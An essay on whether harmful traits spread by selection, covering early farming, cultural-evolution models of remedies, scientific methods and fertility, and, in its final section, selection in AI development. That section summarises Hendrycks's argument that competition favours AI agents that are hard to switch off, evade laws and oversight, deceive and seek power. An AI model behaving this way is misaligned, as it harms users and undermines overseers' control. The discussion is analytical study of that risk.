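Farming populations also shrank, sometimes for centuries. In the central Mediterranean, the population fell for about a thousand years after peaking 7,500 years ago. Khan suggests a cycle in which farmers multiply until the land can barely feed them, suffer hunger and disease, and do better again after a crash or a new crop. If so, people should have been shortest when the population was near its limit. Parkinson and colleagues instead found the lowest average height about 6,500 years ago, near the end of the population decline. Average height was also already falling before farming arrived.

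A larger decline affected much of north-western Europe around 3000 BC. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of the genomes of 132 people from a collective tomb at Bury, 50 km north of Paris. One group used the tomb in about 3200–3100 BC. Burials then stopped, and a second group later used it until about 2470 BC. The researchers found no relatives across the two groups, and their simulations ruled out complete continuity. More than 80% of the second group's ancestry came from an Iberian population. Pollen from the region indicates that forest grew back between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it does when people abandon fields.

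The cause of the first group's disappearance remains unknown. Seersholm and colleagues found plague DNA in 3 of 74 people from the group, too few to show that an epidemic ended it, although plague victims may have been buried elsewhere or not at all. Exhausted soil is another possible cause. Unusually many of the first group's dead were young. A disaster could explain this, but so could rapid population growth, which Bocquet-Appel's method infers from the same pattern. An earlier study of teeth and jaws from Bury found no sign of poor conditions, so the population that vanished may not have been especially unhealthy.

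The people who replaced the first group were also farmers, so farming survived in the Paris Basin even though the first group largely disappeared. Whether farming spread because farmers left more descendants therefore depends on which farmers and what period are meant. The claim is plainly true over the last 10,000 years as a whole, but it was probably false for the builders of the tomb at Bury.

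### From worse health to worse lives

Foraging was a hard life. Among the Agta, 19% of children die before their first birthday, 13.9% between the ages of one and five, and another 6% before fifteen. Violence could also be severe. Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined 61 skeletons from Jebel Sahaba in 2021 and found healed or unhealed wounds on about two-thirds of them. The foragers with relatively good teeth in the Nile comparison came from this same cemetery. If they lived under constant threat of attack, the farmers who came after them could have had better lives despite their worse enamel.

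Farming may not have reduced violence in general, and Rogers thinks violence increased as populations grew and competed. High child mortality among foragers doesn't show that farmers' children fared better, and the infections among settled Agta suggest that farmers' children may have fared worse.

Physical work is also hard to compare. Rogers reports more osteoarthritis, a wearing of the joints, among foragers than among farmers, and thinks farmers probably had lighter workloads. But Wells and Stock describe women in early farming communities of central Europe whose arm bones had borne heavier loads than those of modern athletes, apparently from grinding grain. Farming women also had more pregnancies, and in the Levant their lifespans seem to have shortened relative to men's. So even if the average loss was small, the loss for women could have been larger.

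People who do physical work get hurt whether they forage or farm. Stieglitz (2024), in *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, reports that 80% of Tsimane have at some time cut themselves badly enough to be unable to work. Present-day foragers largely escape heart disease and type 2 diabetes, but so do the Tsimane, who get most of their calories from crops. The low rates of these diseases among foragers are therefore weak evidence of what people lost when they began to farm.

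A height difference of 3 or 4 cm matters mainly because it may reflect years of childhood hunger and illness. But farmers may also have gained stored food, more company or the larger families they wanted. Premise 2 of the argument, that early farming spread while wellbeing declined, is therefore well supported for health in some regions, including the Nile Valley and parts of Europe. It is plausible but much less certain for wellbeing as a whole.

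The answer also depends on how one counts children who died young. If farming mothers had more babies and lost a larger share of them, the loss of wellbeing might be modest when averaged over adults but large when averaged over everyone born.

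## Why farming spread: choice, displacement or a trap

Farming could have spread in several ways despite worse health, and the lesson for other cases depends on which happened. Early farming is an example of selection if farmers pushed foragers off their land, but of a trade-off that people accepted if foragers took up farming because they wanted what it offered. The main explanations make different predictions, although more than one could be true of the same place.

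| Explanation | What happened | What we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Farmers outnumbered foragers and took over their land | Farmers' descendants replace the local people |
| Choice | Foragers wanted something farming offered, such as more children or secure property | Local people take up farming while foraging still feeds them |
| Necessity | Foraging stopped providing enough food | Signs of hardship before farming begins |
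| Trap | Farming helped at first, then the population outgrew foraging | People can give up farming early on but not later |

### Displacement

Assadi thinks competition between communities drove the change. Farming produced more food from a given area than foraging, so farming societies could support more people. As they grew, they fought foragers over land and tended to win. Over thousands of years, the foragers moved away, died or became farmers.

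Farming produced far more food per hectare than foraging. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, cite an estimate that one hectare of early European wheat could provide more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed in a year. Recent foragers used about 60 square kilometres per family of five, roughly 4,000 times as much land as a family living on wheat would need.

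Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farming reached Europe as an idea or with migrants. Ancient DNA has largely settled the question in favour of migrants, who began to arrive from western Anatolia and the Aegean about 8,600 years ago. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared the genomes of 16 foragers and 51 farmers with computer simulations of the migration into central Europe. The simulations that fitted best had about five times as many farmers as foragers, counting only people who contributed to later generations. The two groups hardly mixed when farmers first reached a place, and mixing increased over many generations to only about 5% of encounters.

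This is strong evidence of displacement, but not of constant fighting. In the northern part of the route, the two groups seem to have shared only about a fifth of their resources, and in some regions they lived near each other for thousands of years. (Further south, the researchers assumed full competition instead of estimating it.)

Weak competition can still be enough to drive foragers out if there are many farmers. In a standard model of two competing populations, the number of foragers stops growing when:

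H + αF = K

Here H is the number of foragers, F is the number of farmers, and K is the number of foragers the land could support without farmers. The coefficient α is the effect of one farmer on the foragers' food supply, relative to the effect of one more forager. If α is 0.2 and F is five times K, then αF equals K and the land can support no foragers, so they could have disappeared without any fighting.

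### Choice

In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) tested whether farming was an easier way to get food, which would be the simplest reason to choose it. He estimated how many calories people got from an hour of work, using records of farmers with hand tools and of foragers without guns or vehicles. He included the time farmers spent grinding grain and growing what was later lost in storage. Cereal farming yielded 1,041 kilocalories an hour, 63% of the 1,662 from foraging. That share fell below 60% when Bowles allowed for the risk of bad harvests and the long wait for food.

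The exact ratio is uncertain, because the estimate includes only five foraging populations and their returns varied widely. But most of the likely errors make farming look better compared with foraging than it was. Modern crops yield more than early ones did, and recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers did not want. Life was probably no easier for the first farmers than for foragers.

Planting a few crops could still have made sense, because a forager with a small garden gives up only the least productive hours of gathering, which may yield less than the same hours of gardening. Full-time farming is harder to explain this way, because the last wild foods people give up are the ones that yield the most for the work. Bowles suggests that full-time farming was worthwhile in a few unusual places, and that the farmers there then grew in number faster than their neighbours or defeated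 them.

People may also have wanted more children. Robson, in *A bioeconomic view of the Neolithic transition to agriculture*, models a parent who produces food F and uses K of it for each child's growth, and so can raise F/K children. In the model, larger children produce more food as adults. Robson assumes that natural selection during the long foraging past gave people the preferences that maximise their number of descendants.

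In the model, farming raises F and the population grows. Crowding then spreads disease, and more children die. These deaths reduce the benefit of having many children, but they reduce the benefit of having large children even more. A child's size benefits the parents through grandchildren, so both the child and the grandchildren have to survive. Parents therefore have more children and invest less in each, and people become shorter. This suits the parents, but much of the harm falls on their children.

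Robson's model depends on farming being more productive. In a numerical example with a hundredfold rise in population, farmers must produce at least 92% more than foragers of the same size and number. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Bowles's estimates unless farmers worked far longer hours. The example also includes a 30% fall in life expectancy, which does not appear in the skeletal figures from Wells and Stock.

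In *Rethinking the Origins of Agriculture*, Cohen also doubts that people took up farming to have more descendants. He estimates that the population grew by an average of about 0.1% a year after the transition, too slowly for anyone to notice, whereas people would have noticed that they were ill more often. Robson could reply that parents only had to want children, not know how fast the population was growing.

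Bowles and Choi propose that secure property attracted people to farming. Two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, once planted rice. Other Batek harvested the crop and felt obliged to share it with the whole group, so the two men gave up farming. Someone who works for months before a harvest needs to know that others will respect their claim to it. But respecting other people's property brings little benefit if nobody else does the same.

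In Bowles and Choi's model, foraging with sharing and farming with private property are both stable, and moving from one to the other requires many people to change together. They think this happened first among settled foragers who already owned houses and food stores. Crops and tame animals are easier to claim and defend than wild herds, so farming could have reduced quarrels even if it produced no more food. Fewer quarrels would improve wellbeing but leave little trace on skeletons.

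Their account explains why farming began independently in only about a dozen places, even though foragers everywhere knew how plants grow. It also fits the finding that only 21% of 870 recent small-scale societies got between 35% and 65% of their food from farming, while 46% relied almost entirely on either farming or foraging. Parts of Australia were well suited to crops, but foragers there never took up farming. Some Californian peoples had private property and still did not farm, so property alone cannot have been enough to make people farm.

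However, the evidence for property before farming is indirect and consists mostly of houses and storage places. Bowles and Choi also acknowledge that a village of a hundred families would be very unlikely to switch by chance, as their model requires. They suggest that villagers may have discussed the change and agreed on it.

### Necessity

In 1977 Cohen argued that population pressure had forced people to farm. He defined population pressure as an imbalance between a population, the foods it chose and the amount of work it was used to. In his account, people under pressure had to work harder or eat foods they had previously avoided, and eventually they planted crops.

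Bowles and Choi object that the first farming in the Levant followed almost eight centuries of level or falling population. The climate was also becoming warmer and more stable. Cohen now accepts that he overestimated population growth and that the changing climate may have been the main common cause. He still thinks foraging was becoming harder, and points out that pressure can also come from shrinking resources. This makes his theory more defensible but harder to test, since almost any shortage would count as pressure.

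Overhunting is one possible cause of a shortage. In the model in *Overkill, Extinction, and the Neolithic Revolution* (Kumagai, 2024), nobody owned the wild herds, so hunters had little reason to spare them. Some large plant-eaters became too few to recover, and hunting yielded less. Eventually farming was the better use of people's time, even though it was no better than hunting had once been.

Kumagai estimated how much prey each region had lost to extinction and compared this with when farming began there. Local customs might have affected both hunting and farming, so he also predicted extinctions from the animals' legs and digestive systems, which determine how easily hunters can catch them. By either method, farming began earlier or was more likely to begin where more prey had been lost. But Kumagai also cites a study by Riahi in which farming was most likely to arise independently at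 intermediate levels of extinction rather than the highest.

According to Robson, the economist Luis Locay proposed testing for a shortage of prey by checking whether health and height declined before farming began. Stock and colleagues found that people in most regions had become smaller before farming, although settling down could also explain this. If foraging had already deteriorated, comparing early farmers with the well-fed foragers of a much earlier period is misleading. Farming might have been better than the foraging that was still possible.

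### The trap

The change to farming was slow in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land in south-west Asia where wheat and barley first became crops. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes it as a series of small steps that each gave people a little more control over their food plants. At first, people could still give up growing food. Those at Ohalo II, in the Levant, grew wild cereals about 23,000 years ago and then apparently stopped. *Spread of the cycles* notes that some later peoples also returned from farming to foraging.

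Population growth could have closed off this way back, through a mechanism named after the English economist Thomas Malthus:

1. A new technique gives each person more food.
2. Better-fed people have more surviving children, so the population grows.
3. Because good land is limited, each additional person adds less food than the one before, and food per person falls.
4. Growth stops when food per person is so low that births only just replace deaths.

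Suppose a valley feeds 1,000 foragers, who have just enough children to replace themselves. Farming doubles the food supply, and the first farmers eat twice as well as their parents. Once the population reaches 2,000, each person has only as much food as a forager had. At Cohen's growth rate of 0.1% a year, this takes about 700 years, so no one lives through the whole change. By then, foraging could feed only half the population.

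The mechanism so far explains why farmers ended up no better fed than foragers, but not why they ended up worse off. For that, the population must be able to keep growing at a lower standard of living than before. In Kumagai's model, population is stable when income per person is:

y* = c/(1 − kp)

Here c is the consumption a person needs to subsist, p is the share of a parent's income that each child costs, and k is larger when people value leisure more relative to children. Food technology does not appear in the formula, so better farming has no lasting effect on income. However, long-run income falls when children cost less to raise. Bowles notes that settled families could raise children more cheaply because they moved around less. If this reduced kp from 0.4 to 0.3, long-run income would fall by about 14%.

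In a Malthusian world, disease leaves survivors with more food. If more people die, each survivor has more land, and the population stops growing at a higher level of food per person. Early farmers could therefore have been sicker than foragers without being hungrier.

Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, argues that the Malthusian mechanism cannot by itself explain why living standards stagnated before industry. That mechanism holds down food per person, but people also enjoy things that do not help them have more children, such as music or fine cloth. If luxury production had improved faster than food production, life would have become more comfortable even though nobody had more to eat.

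Wu's explanation is selection between groups through migration. A group that puts its effort into food becomes crowded and sends out migrants, who take its way of life with them. A group that puts its effort into comforts has fewer people and attracts newcomers, whose customs gradually replace its own. Wu proves that, in the model, even a very small bias in migration can cancel a strong tendency for living standards to grow. The proof doesn't establish whether real migration had this bias, which is a historical question. If real migration did have it, farming societies could have stayed poor for thousands of years while their techniques improved.

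Living standards have risen enormously since the industrial revolution, but Assadi suspects that the rise is temporary. If there is a limit to the wealth people can get from given resources, income per person cannot grow forever, and population growth could then bring it back down to subsistence. He adds that technology now changes conditions too fast for the most competitive customs to take over, but they may have time to if progress slows.

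### Which explanations involve selection

Displacement is selection in the strict sense, because farming spread when farmers left more descendants than foragers. Wu's mechanism is also selection, but it acts on groups and their customs. The choice and trap explanations begin with people deciding what is best for their own families. In the trap, the harm comes later, when many families' children have to share a limited amount of land. If people took up farming out of necessity, part of the loss came before farming, and farming may have been a sensible response to it.

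Displacement is clearly the best explanation for much of Europe. Forager ancestry is more common in farming populations east of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic, so local people there probably played a larger part in the spread of farming. In south-west Asia, the early farmers of Iran and the Aegean were genetically distinct, which suggests that farming passed between peoples. At Boncuklu in Anatolia, people grew crops on a small scale while still hunting and gathering. Choice and gradual adoption explain the spread in this region better than conquest does, though necessity may also have contributed, since people in the Levant were already becoming shorter.

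The people of Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, lived by fishing with nets and later grew beans and avocados. They probably owned their fishing gear, so Bowles and Choi's account is plausible there. In China, height changed little, so there is less of a loss to explain. *Unravelling domestication* rejects any single explanation for such different places. Cohen replies that so many independent beginnings within a few thousand years are unlikely to be a coincidence. A stable climate could account for the timing by making farming possible in many places, even if people's reasons for taking it up differed.

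### Diamond's "worst mistake"

In *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race*, Diamond (1987) called the adoption of farming "in many ways a catastrophe from which we have never recovered". Assadi agrees that most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life, but replies that nobody made that choice for humanity.

This is convincing where farmers displaced foragers, because the foragers who lost their land had not made a bad decision about farming. It is less complete where local people chose to take up farming, since some may have misjudged how much work or illness it would bring. They could correct such a mistake by going back to foraging while there was still enough wild food, but their descendants in a crowded valley could not, even if they knew foragers had lived better.

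## Models of how harmful customs spread

Farming spread partly through farmers' children and partly through neighbours who took it up. People can learn a custom from almost anyone, whereas they get their genes only from their parents. Models of cultural evolution describe how customs, beliefs and techniques change as people learn, copy, and keep or drop them. In some models, a custom spreads even though it leaves people with fewer children, longer illnesses or less reliable science.

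### How people learn customs

A child has two genetic parents but can have many cultural ones. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, point out that cultural parents may also contribute very unequally. *Model 6*, part of a tutorial on cultural evolution, lists relatives, teachers, peers and strangers known only through books or the internet.

According to Irons, in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, learners also tend to copy people of high status, do what most others do, and copy what seems to work. Researchers call these tendencies learning biases. *Dual Inheritance Theory* cites studies in which respected, well-connected local people strongly influenced which new technologies others adopted. Copying such people saves learners the trouble of testing everything themselves, but it can also pass on harmful habits. For example, someone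 who imitates a rich merchant's bookkeeping may also pick up the merchant's drinking.

Copying the majority can also be useful. Henrich and Boyd, in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, describe an earlier model in which it was adaptive. Copying the majority makes groups more different from one another. If each learner observes three people and does what most of them do, about 65% of learners will take up a custom that 60% of a village follows, but only about 35% will take up one that 40% follows. A harmful custom that is already common is therefore hard to dislodge, and a useful new one may never become established.

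People also modify what they learn, often by mixing several versions. Some critics thought that this would average away the differences selection needs. McElreath and Henrich reply with a model in which each learner takes the average of two people's behaviour and makes some errors:

V′ = ½(V + ε)

V is the variance in behaviour before learning, V′ is the variance afterwards, and ε is the variance of the errors. If V is 20 and ε is 4, the variance falls to 12, then 8, then 6, and approaches 4. At 4, errors add as much variation as averaging removes, so some variation remains for selection to act on.

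### Customs that cost children

In *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, Boyd and Richerson (1976) compare how well genes and customs spread. People pass genes to their children, but they can pass a custom to anyone who learns it from them. A custom can therefore gain followers if it leads people to raise fewer children and teach more pupils. Boyd and Richerson suggest a celibate priesthood as a possible example.

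In its simplest form, the condition is that the custom must win its followers more additional pupils than it costs them children:

p₁ − p₀ > c₀ − c₁

Here p is the number of pupils outside the family who take up a person's custom, and c is the number of children who do. The subscript 1 stands for the harmful custom and 0 for its rival. If priests have three pupils and no children, while farmers have two children and no pupils, the priesthood grows faster. But celibacy could not take over a whole population for long, because someone must have the children who become pupils.

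A custom of having fewer children, rather than none, could take over. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, model a population of fast and slow reproducers. Both types die at the same rate, and crowding limits births. People switch between the two types by imitation, but more of them switch from fast to slow than the other way. Slow reproduction takes over if:

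d < r_s/(1 + (r_f − r_s)/β)

Here d is the death rate, r_f and r_s are the birth rates of fast and slow reproducers without crowding, and β measures how far imitation favours slow reproduction. As an invented example, suppose the birth rates are 5% and 4% a year and β is 1% a year. Slow reproduction then takes over if fewer than 2% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy above 50 years. Fast reproduction takes over if more than 2.5% die each year, and both persist at death rates in between.

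The death rate matters because births in a full population can only replace deaths. When few people die, there is little room for more children, so fast reproducers gain little from their higher birth rate, while imitation continues as before. The result depends on β being positive. Wodarz and colleagues assume it is because people with fewer children can put more of their resources into wealth and status, which makes others more likely to copy them.

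Genes could limit the spread of harmful customs. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, sets out the argument that if learned behaviour tended to reduce reproduction, natural selection would alter or destroy the capacity for culture. Boyd and Richerson accept a version of this argument. In their model, learned behaviour as a whole must help people reproduce, but individual customs may still hinder reproduction. The simulations in *Examining the Possibility of Maladaptive Cultural Evolution through Oblique Transmission* suggest a further limit, because a tendency to learn from people other than one's parents evolved only under limited conditions.

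Harmful customs can also spread by association with useful genes, a case of the correlated traits discussed earlier. *Genes, Culture, and Agriculture* (O'Brien and Laland, 2012) describes models in which a practice such as planting a crop changes which genes are advantageous. If people who plant the crop are also more likely to carry those genes, the practice spreads as their descendants multiply, even if planting itself is harmful.

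### Remedies that do not cure

A medical treatment can spread because it fails, since people who stay sick may keep using it and others may copy them. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models sick people who copy the remedies they see other sick people using. They do not judge how well a remedy works for others, because it is hard to know whether someone has the same illness or would have recovered anyway. They do judge their own progress, and the more slowly they recover, the more likely they are to give up the remedy.

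In the simplest version, people fall ill once and stop using the remedy when they recover. The average number of new users each user brings is:

w = a/(g + q + m)

Here a is the number of people who copy a sick user per year, g is the recovery rate, q is the rate at which users give up the remedy, and m is the death rate while ill. A better remedy lowers q, which helps it spread, but raises g, which shortens the time others have to see it used.

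With Tanaka and colleagues' default values, a is 12 and m is 0.024. Without a remedy the illness lasts two months on average, so the recovery rate g is 6 a year. Users of a useless remedy give up at a rate of 2 a year, so each brings 12/(6 + 2 + 0.024), or about 1.50, new users, and the remedy spreads. A remedy that doubles the recovery rate raises g to 12 and cuts the rate of giving up to about 0.1, so each user brings about 0.99 new users and the remedy slowly disappears.

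The table also includes a remedy that makes the illness last longer. The last column shows what happens if users keep using the remedy after they recover and others copy them at a tenth of the earlier rate.

| Remedy | Average illness with continued use | New users per user, if use stops at recovery | New users per user, if use continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the recovery rate by a third | 3 months | 1.27 | 1.36 |
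| Has no effect | 2 months | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Doubles the recovery rate | 1 month | 0.99 | 11.27 |

Continued use reverses the result because satisfied users keep the effective remedy for years. Repeated illness usually favours effective remedies too, since people who recover quickly and fall ill again get more chances to show others what they use.

The example shows only what could happen, because Tanaka and colleagues chose the default rate of giving up so that a useless remedy would spread best. If people give up on failing remedies faster than this, effective remedies spread best, and if they give up more slowly, harmful ones can. Social pressure to keep using traditional remedies could make people slower to give up.

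Many poor remedies are in circulation. Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines because they were unsafe or ineffective. But this doesn't show that the remedies spread because patients stayed ill longer. People might also use them because they are cheap or no effective treatment is available.

In this model the harm helps the remedy spread, whereas in the earlier example of crop yields, low wellbeing only accompanied a trait that spread. An AI product that kept users engaged by leaving their problems unsolved would be similar.

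### Poor methods in science

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, model a similar process among laboratories. They assume every scientist is honest. In the model, laboratories differ in how much care they take to avoid false results, and careful studies take longer. Journals publish new positive results but not negative ones, and the laboratories with the most successful publications are the most likely to train people who start their own laboratories.

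If a laboratory detects 80% of true effects, its rate of false positives is:

α = 0.8/(1 + 0.2e)

A laboratory with effort e, on a scale from 1 to 100, begins a new study in a given period with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀e. One in ten of the hypotheses it tests is true. These assumptions are enough to calculate how many papers a laboratory publishes at each level of effort.

| Effort | False positive rate | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are false |
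|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 88% |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes two and a half times as many papers. It also makes slightly more true discoveries because it runs more studies, but readers have to find them among many more false ones.

In the simulations, 100 laboratories began with effort at 75. In each period an old laboratory closed, and a successful one founded a new laboratory with nearly the same methods. Over time, effort fell almost to the minimum and most published findings were false. This happened without anyone deciding to be careless, because careful laboratories published less and so founded fewer new ones.

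Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, in which laboratories repeat published studies to check them. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing it. Effort still fell to its minimum, although more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Replication lowered the average payoff of careless laboratories, but a few escaped detection by luck and often did best of all. Because the model gives the most successful laboratories most of the successors, these few were enough to keep low effort spreading.

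The model in *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) differs in assuming that effort also helps laboratories choose better hypotheses, which makes good methods stable. With little effort, 1% of the hypotheses a laboratory tested were true, and with a great deal of effort the share approached 25%. Under this assumption, effort rose and false positives stayed rare. A laboratory that became slightly less careful would test more false ideas and recognise most of them as false, so it would have fewer positive results to publish.

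When Stewart and Plotkin instead gave every laboratory hypotheses that were true 25% of the time, with no effort required, methods deteriorated again. Good hypotheses alone were therefore not enough to prevent the decline, and care also had to increase the number of papers a laboratory published. Poor science also remained a stable outcome in their model, and a community that started with too little effort ended up there.

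Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this chance did not improve over the period, despite repeated warnings. This fits their model, but scientists may also have misunderstood the statistics or lacked money for larger studies.

Psychology has improved since then. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* examined 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024 and found that results had become statistically stronger in every branch of the field. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* reports that the median social psychology study grew from 80–100 participants to about 250. Top journals used to publish weaker results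 than other journals on average, but now favour stronger ones. Researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to publish the weakest results, perhaps largely because they choose difficult and expensive topics.

These improvements are evidence against the idea that decline is inevitable. They are also consistent with Smaldino and McElreath's view that better methods require institutions to change what they reward, as leading journals partly did.

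### Fewer descendants and worse lives

Biologists call a behaviour maladaptive if it leaves people with fewer descendants. Such a behaviour isn't necessarily bad for wellbeing. Having small families, unlike early farming, is probably maladaptive but may improve people's lives.

In the nineteenth century, birth rates began to fall in several countries that were becoming richer, usually after death rates had fallen. Robin Hanson's blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes an explanation by Richerson and Boyd. Modern economies need educated professionals, who earn well and have prestige. The beliefs and values that help people succeed in these careers may also lead them to have fewer children, and others imitate them because they are successful. Richerson and Boyd had already discussed falling birth rates in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*.

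Wodarz and colleagues show that imitation could work quickly enough. In their simulations, lower death rates substantially reduced fertility within one to three generations. If people could also copy each other's family size imperfectly, so that smaller and smaller families appeared, fertility could fall below the level needed to replace the population.

There are other explanations for the fall in births. Parents may have fewer children to invest more in each, which in some conditions might even leave them with more descendants. Instincts that evolved in a different environment may no longer lead to large families. People may also now spend less time with relatives, who may encourage them to have children more than friends and colleagues do. These explanations can all be partly true, and a model that reproduces the fall in births doesn't establish which mattered most.

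Small families can spare women dangerous pregnancies and leave parents with more time and money for each child. In German-speaking countries, people have reported an average ideal family size of about 1.7 children. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, this is some evidence that small families suit them. But people may have learned that ideal by copying others, and some have fewer children than they want. Small families plausibly make people's lives better, but showing this requires evidence about wellbeing, which birth rates don't provide.

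### Forces against harmful customs

People can often tell what works. A farmer whose neighbour gets a better harvest from new seed can see the difference within a year and ask for some. People who learn this way favour useful customs directly. In Tanaka and colleagues' model, useless remedies would have spread less easily if observers had judged the results for themselves.

Copying what works is most effective when benefits are quick and visible. A parent may notice that a child is often ill without knowing that the cause is a crowded village or a diet of porridge. Learners may also copy a custom that benefits them but harms somebody else. A young scientist can see that short, careless studies lead to jobs, and copying what works will then spread poor methods.

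Competition between groups can favour customs that individuals would not adopt for their own advantage. Richerson and colleagues argue that this process, known as cultural group selection, helps explain why people cooperate in large societies. Suppose officials take bribes in one society but not in another. An official would gain by taking them in either, but the society without bribery may collect more taxes, defend itself better and attract migrants. Its institutions can then spread through conquest, migration or imitation by its neighbours.

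For this to work, groups have to remain different while they compete. If officials move freely between societies and bring their habits, the difference may disappear before it affects which society does better. Copying the majority helps preserve differences, because newcomers tend to take up local customs. In 1976 Boyd and Richerson were still cautious about how much cooperation this process could explain, because selection among individuals might also produce complex social behaviour.

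Group selection favours customs that help a group compete, whether or not they improve wellbeing. It can therefore correct a harmful custom only if the custom weakens the group. Honest courts help a society compete and make life better for most people in it, but harsh military training might help it compete just as much. In Wu's model, competition between groups even kept living standards low.

### Hanson on cultural drift

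Hanson's 1998 essay on space settlers described a future with too much selection, but more recently Hanson has worried that there is too little selection on culture. The world once had many societies with different customs, and war, famine and disease destroyed some of those whose customs served them badly. Now societies are fewer and more alike, and they seldom collapse, while their values change quickly. Shared values can therefore move in a harmful direction without competition to correct them, which Hanson calls cultural drift.

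Low fertility is Hanson's leading example. If most of the world adopts small families, its population will eventually shrink. The Amish and Hutterites, North American religious communities that keep partly apart from the surrounding society, still have large families, and groups like these could in time replace much of the present population. In terms of the earlier inequality, their members have fewer outside teachers to learn the custom of small families from, so the number of children matters more.

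Selection through the survival of whole societies has weakened, but some other kinds of selection are still strong. If small families spread because people imitate those with successful careers, then selection among customs is strong and favours low fertility. Businesses and technologies also still compete intensely. Hanson worries mainly about values that nearly everyone in a society shares, which ordinary competition within it does little to test.

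The main objection is that Hanson judges customs by survival rather than wellbeing. If survival is the test, early farming was a success and small families are a failure. Someone concerned with average wellbeing could judge both the opposite way. Hanson could answer that a culture has to survive if future people are to benefit from it, and a totalist would add that many good lives may never happen if populations shrink. These are reasons to care about survival, but they don't show that stronger selection would favour the customs that make lives go well.

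## Whether AI systems are under natural selection or are bred

In the models of the previous section, harmful customs and careless methods spread even though nobody intended it. Whether AI could become worse for people in the same way depends partly on who decides which systems multiply. Some researchers think competition already exposes AI systems to natural selection much like that in the wild. Others think people breed AI as they breed dogs and wheat, and breeders mostly get what they want.

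### Four populations

At least four kinds of thing multiply in the AI industry, and selection can act differently on each.

| Population | What varies | What later versions inherit | What decides which variants multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and agent set-ups | Instructions, tools, stored memories, division of work | Text, code and memory files | Test scores, and users who copy a set-up that works |
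| Models | Design, training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Weights, data, training methods, other models' answers | Developers' tests and budgets, and programmers' choices among downloadable models |
| Products | Price, features, manner, the model inside | Code, existing users, ideas taken from rivals | Buyers and advertisers |
| Firms | Strategy, safety rules, routines | Staff, capital, habits that rivals imitate | Investors, customers and governments |

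An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Its set-up can change while the model inside stays the same. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), for instance, researchers evolved prompts for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) mentions Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. Such an agent can pass on what it has learned without anybody making a new copy of it.

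Models descend from one another in several ways. A developer can continue training from an old model's weights, or train a new model from scratch with the same data and methods. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, so descent can cross companies. Programmers who download a model can attach adapters, small sets of extra weights that change its behaviour, or merge several models into one.

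A product can die out while its maker survives. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of Internet Explorer. Microsoft prevented people from removing the browser, but they stopped using it anyway as it became slow and unreliable. Microsoft then turned to a new browser, Edge, built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so that technology spread even through a rival's product.

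Firms rarely have anything like offspring. They grow, shrink and imitate one another, and when one fails, its staff take their habits elsewhere. Selection among firms is therefore harder to trace than selection among prompts, models and products, but it affects them because firms choose the tests they have to pass.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition may make natural selection the dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

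To support the claim about competition, Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because users have different needs. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers customise, imitate and reuse what worked. Some agents will also spread faster than others. Being accurate or cheap will help an agent spread, but so will merely seeming useful or being hard to switch off. A company is more likely to remove an agent if it can do so in a minute than if its daily operations depend on that agent.

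This could favour selfish behaviour. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. If those agents earn more, other companies will copy them. Hendrycks also expects oversight to shrink. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year may stop checking the AI's work and give it vaguer, broader instructions.

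The agents don't need to intend any of this. Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody unemployed is often selfish in this sense. A successful tractor that replaces farm workers also fits the definition, so the conclusion is partly less alarming than it sounds. But he also expects successful AI agents to deceive people and seek power.

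His historical evidence is that AI systems have become less transparent. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but nobody fully understands how today's models reach their answers. This shows that developers gave up a safety feature for better performance. It is not evidence that the systems became more selfish, because a system can be hard to understand and still do what its users want.

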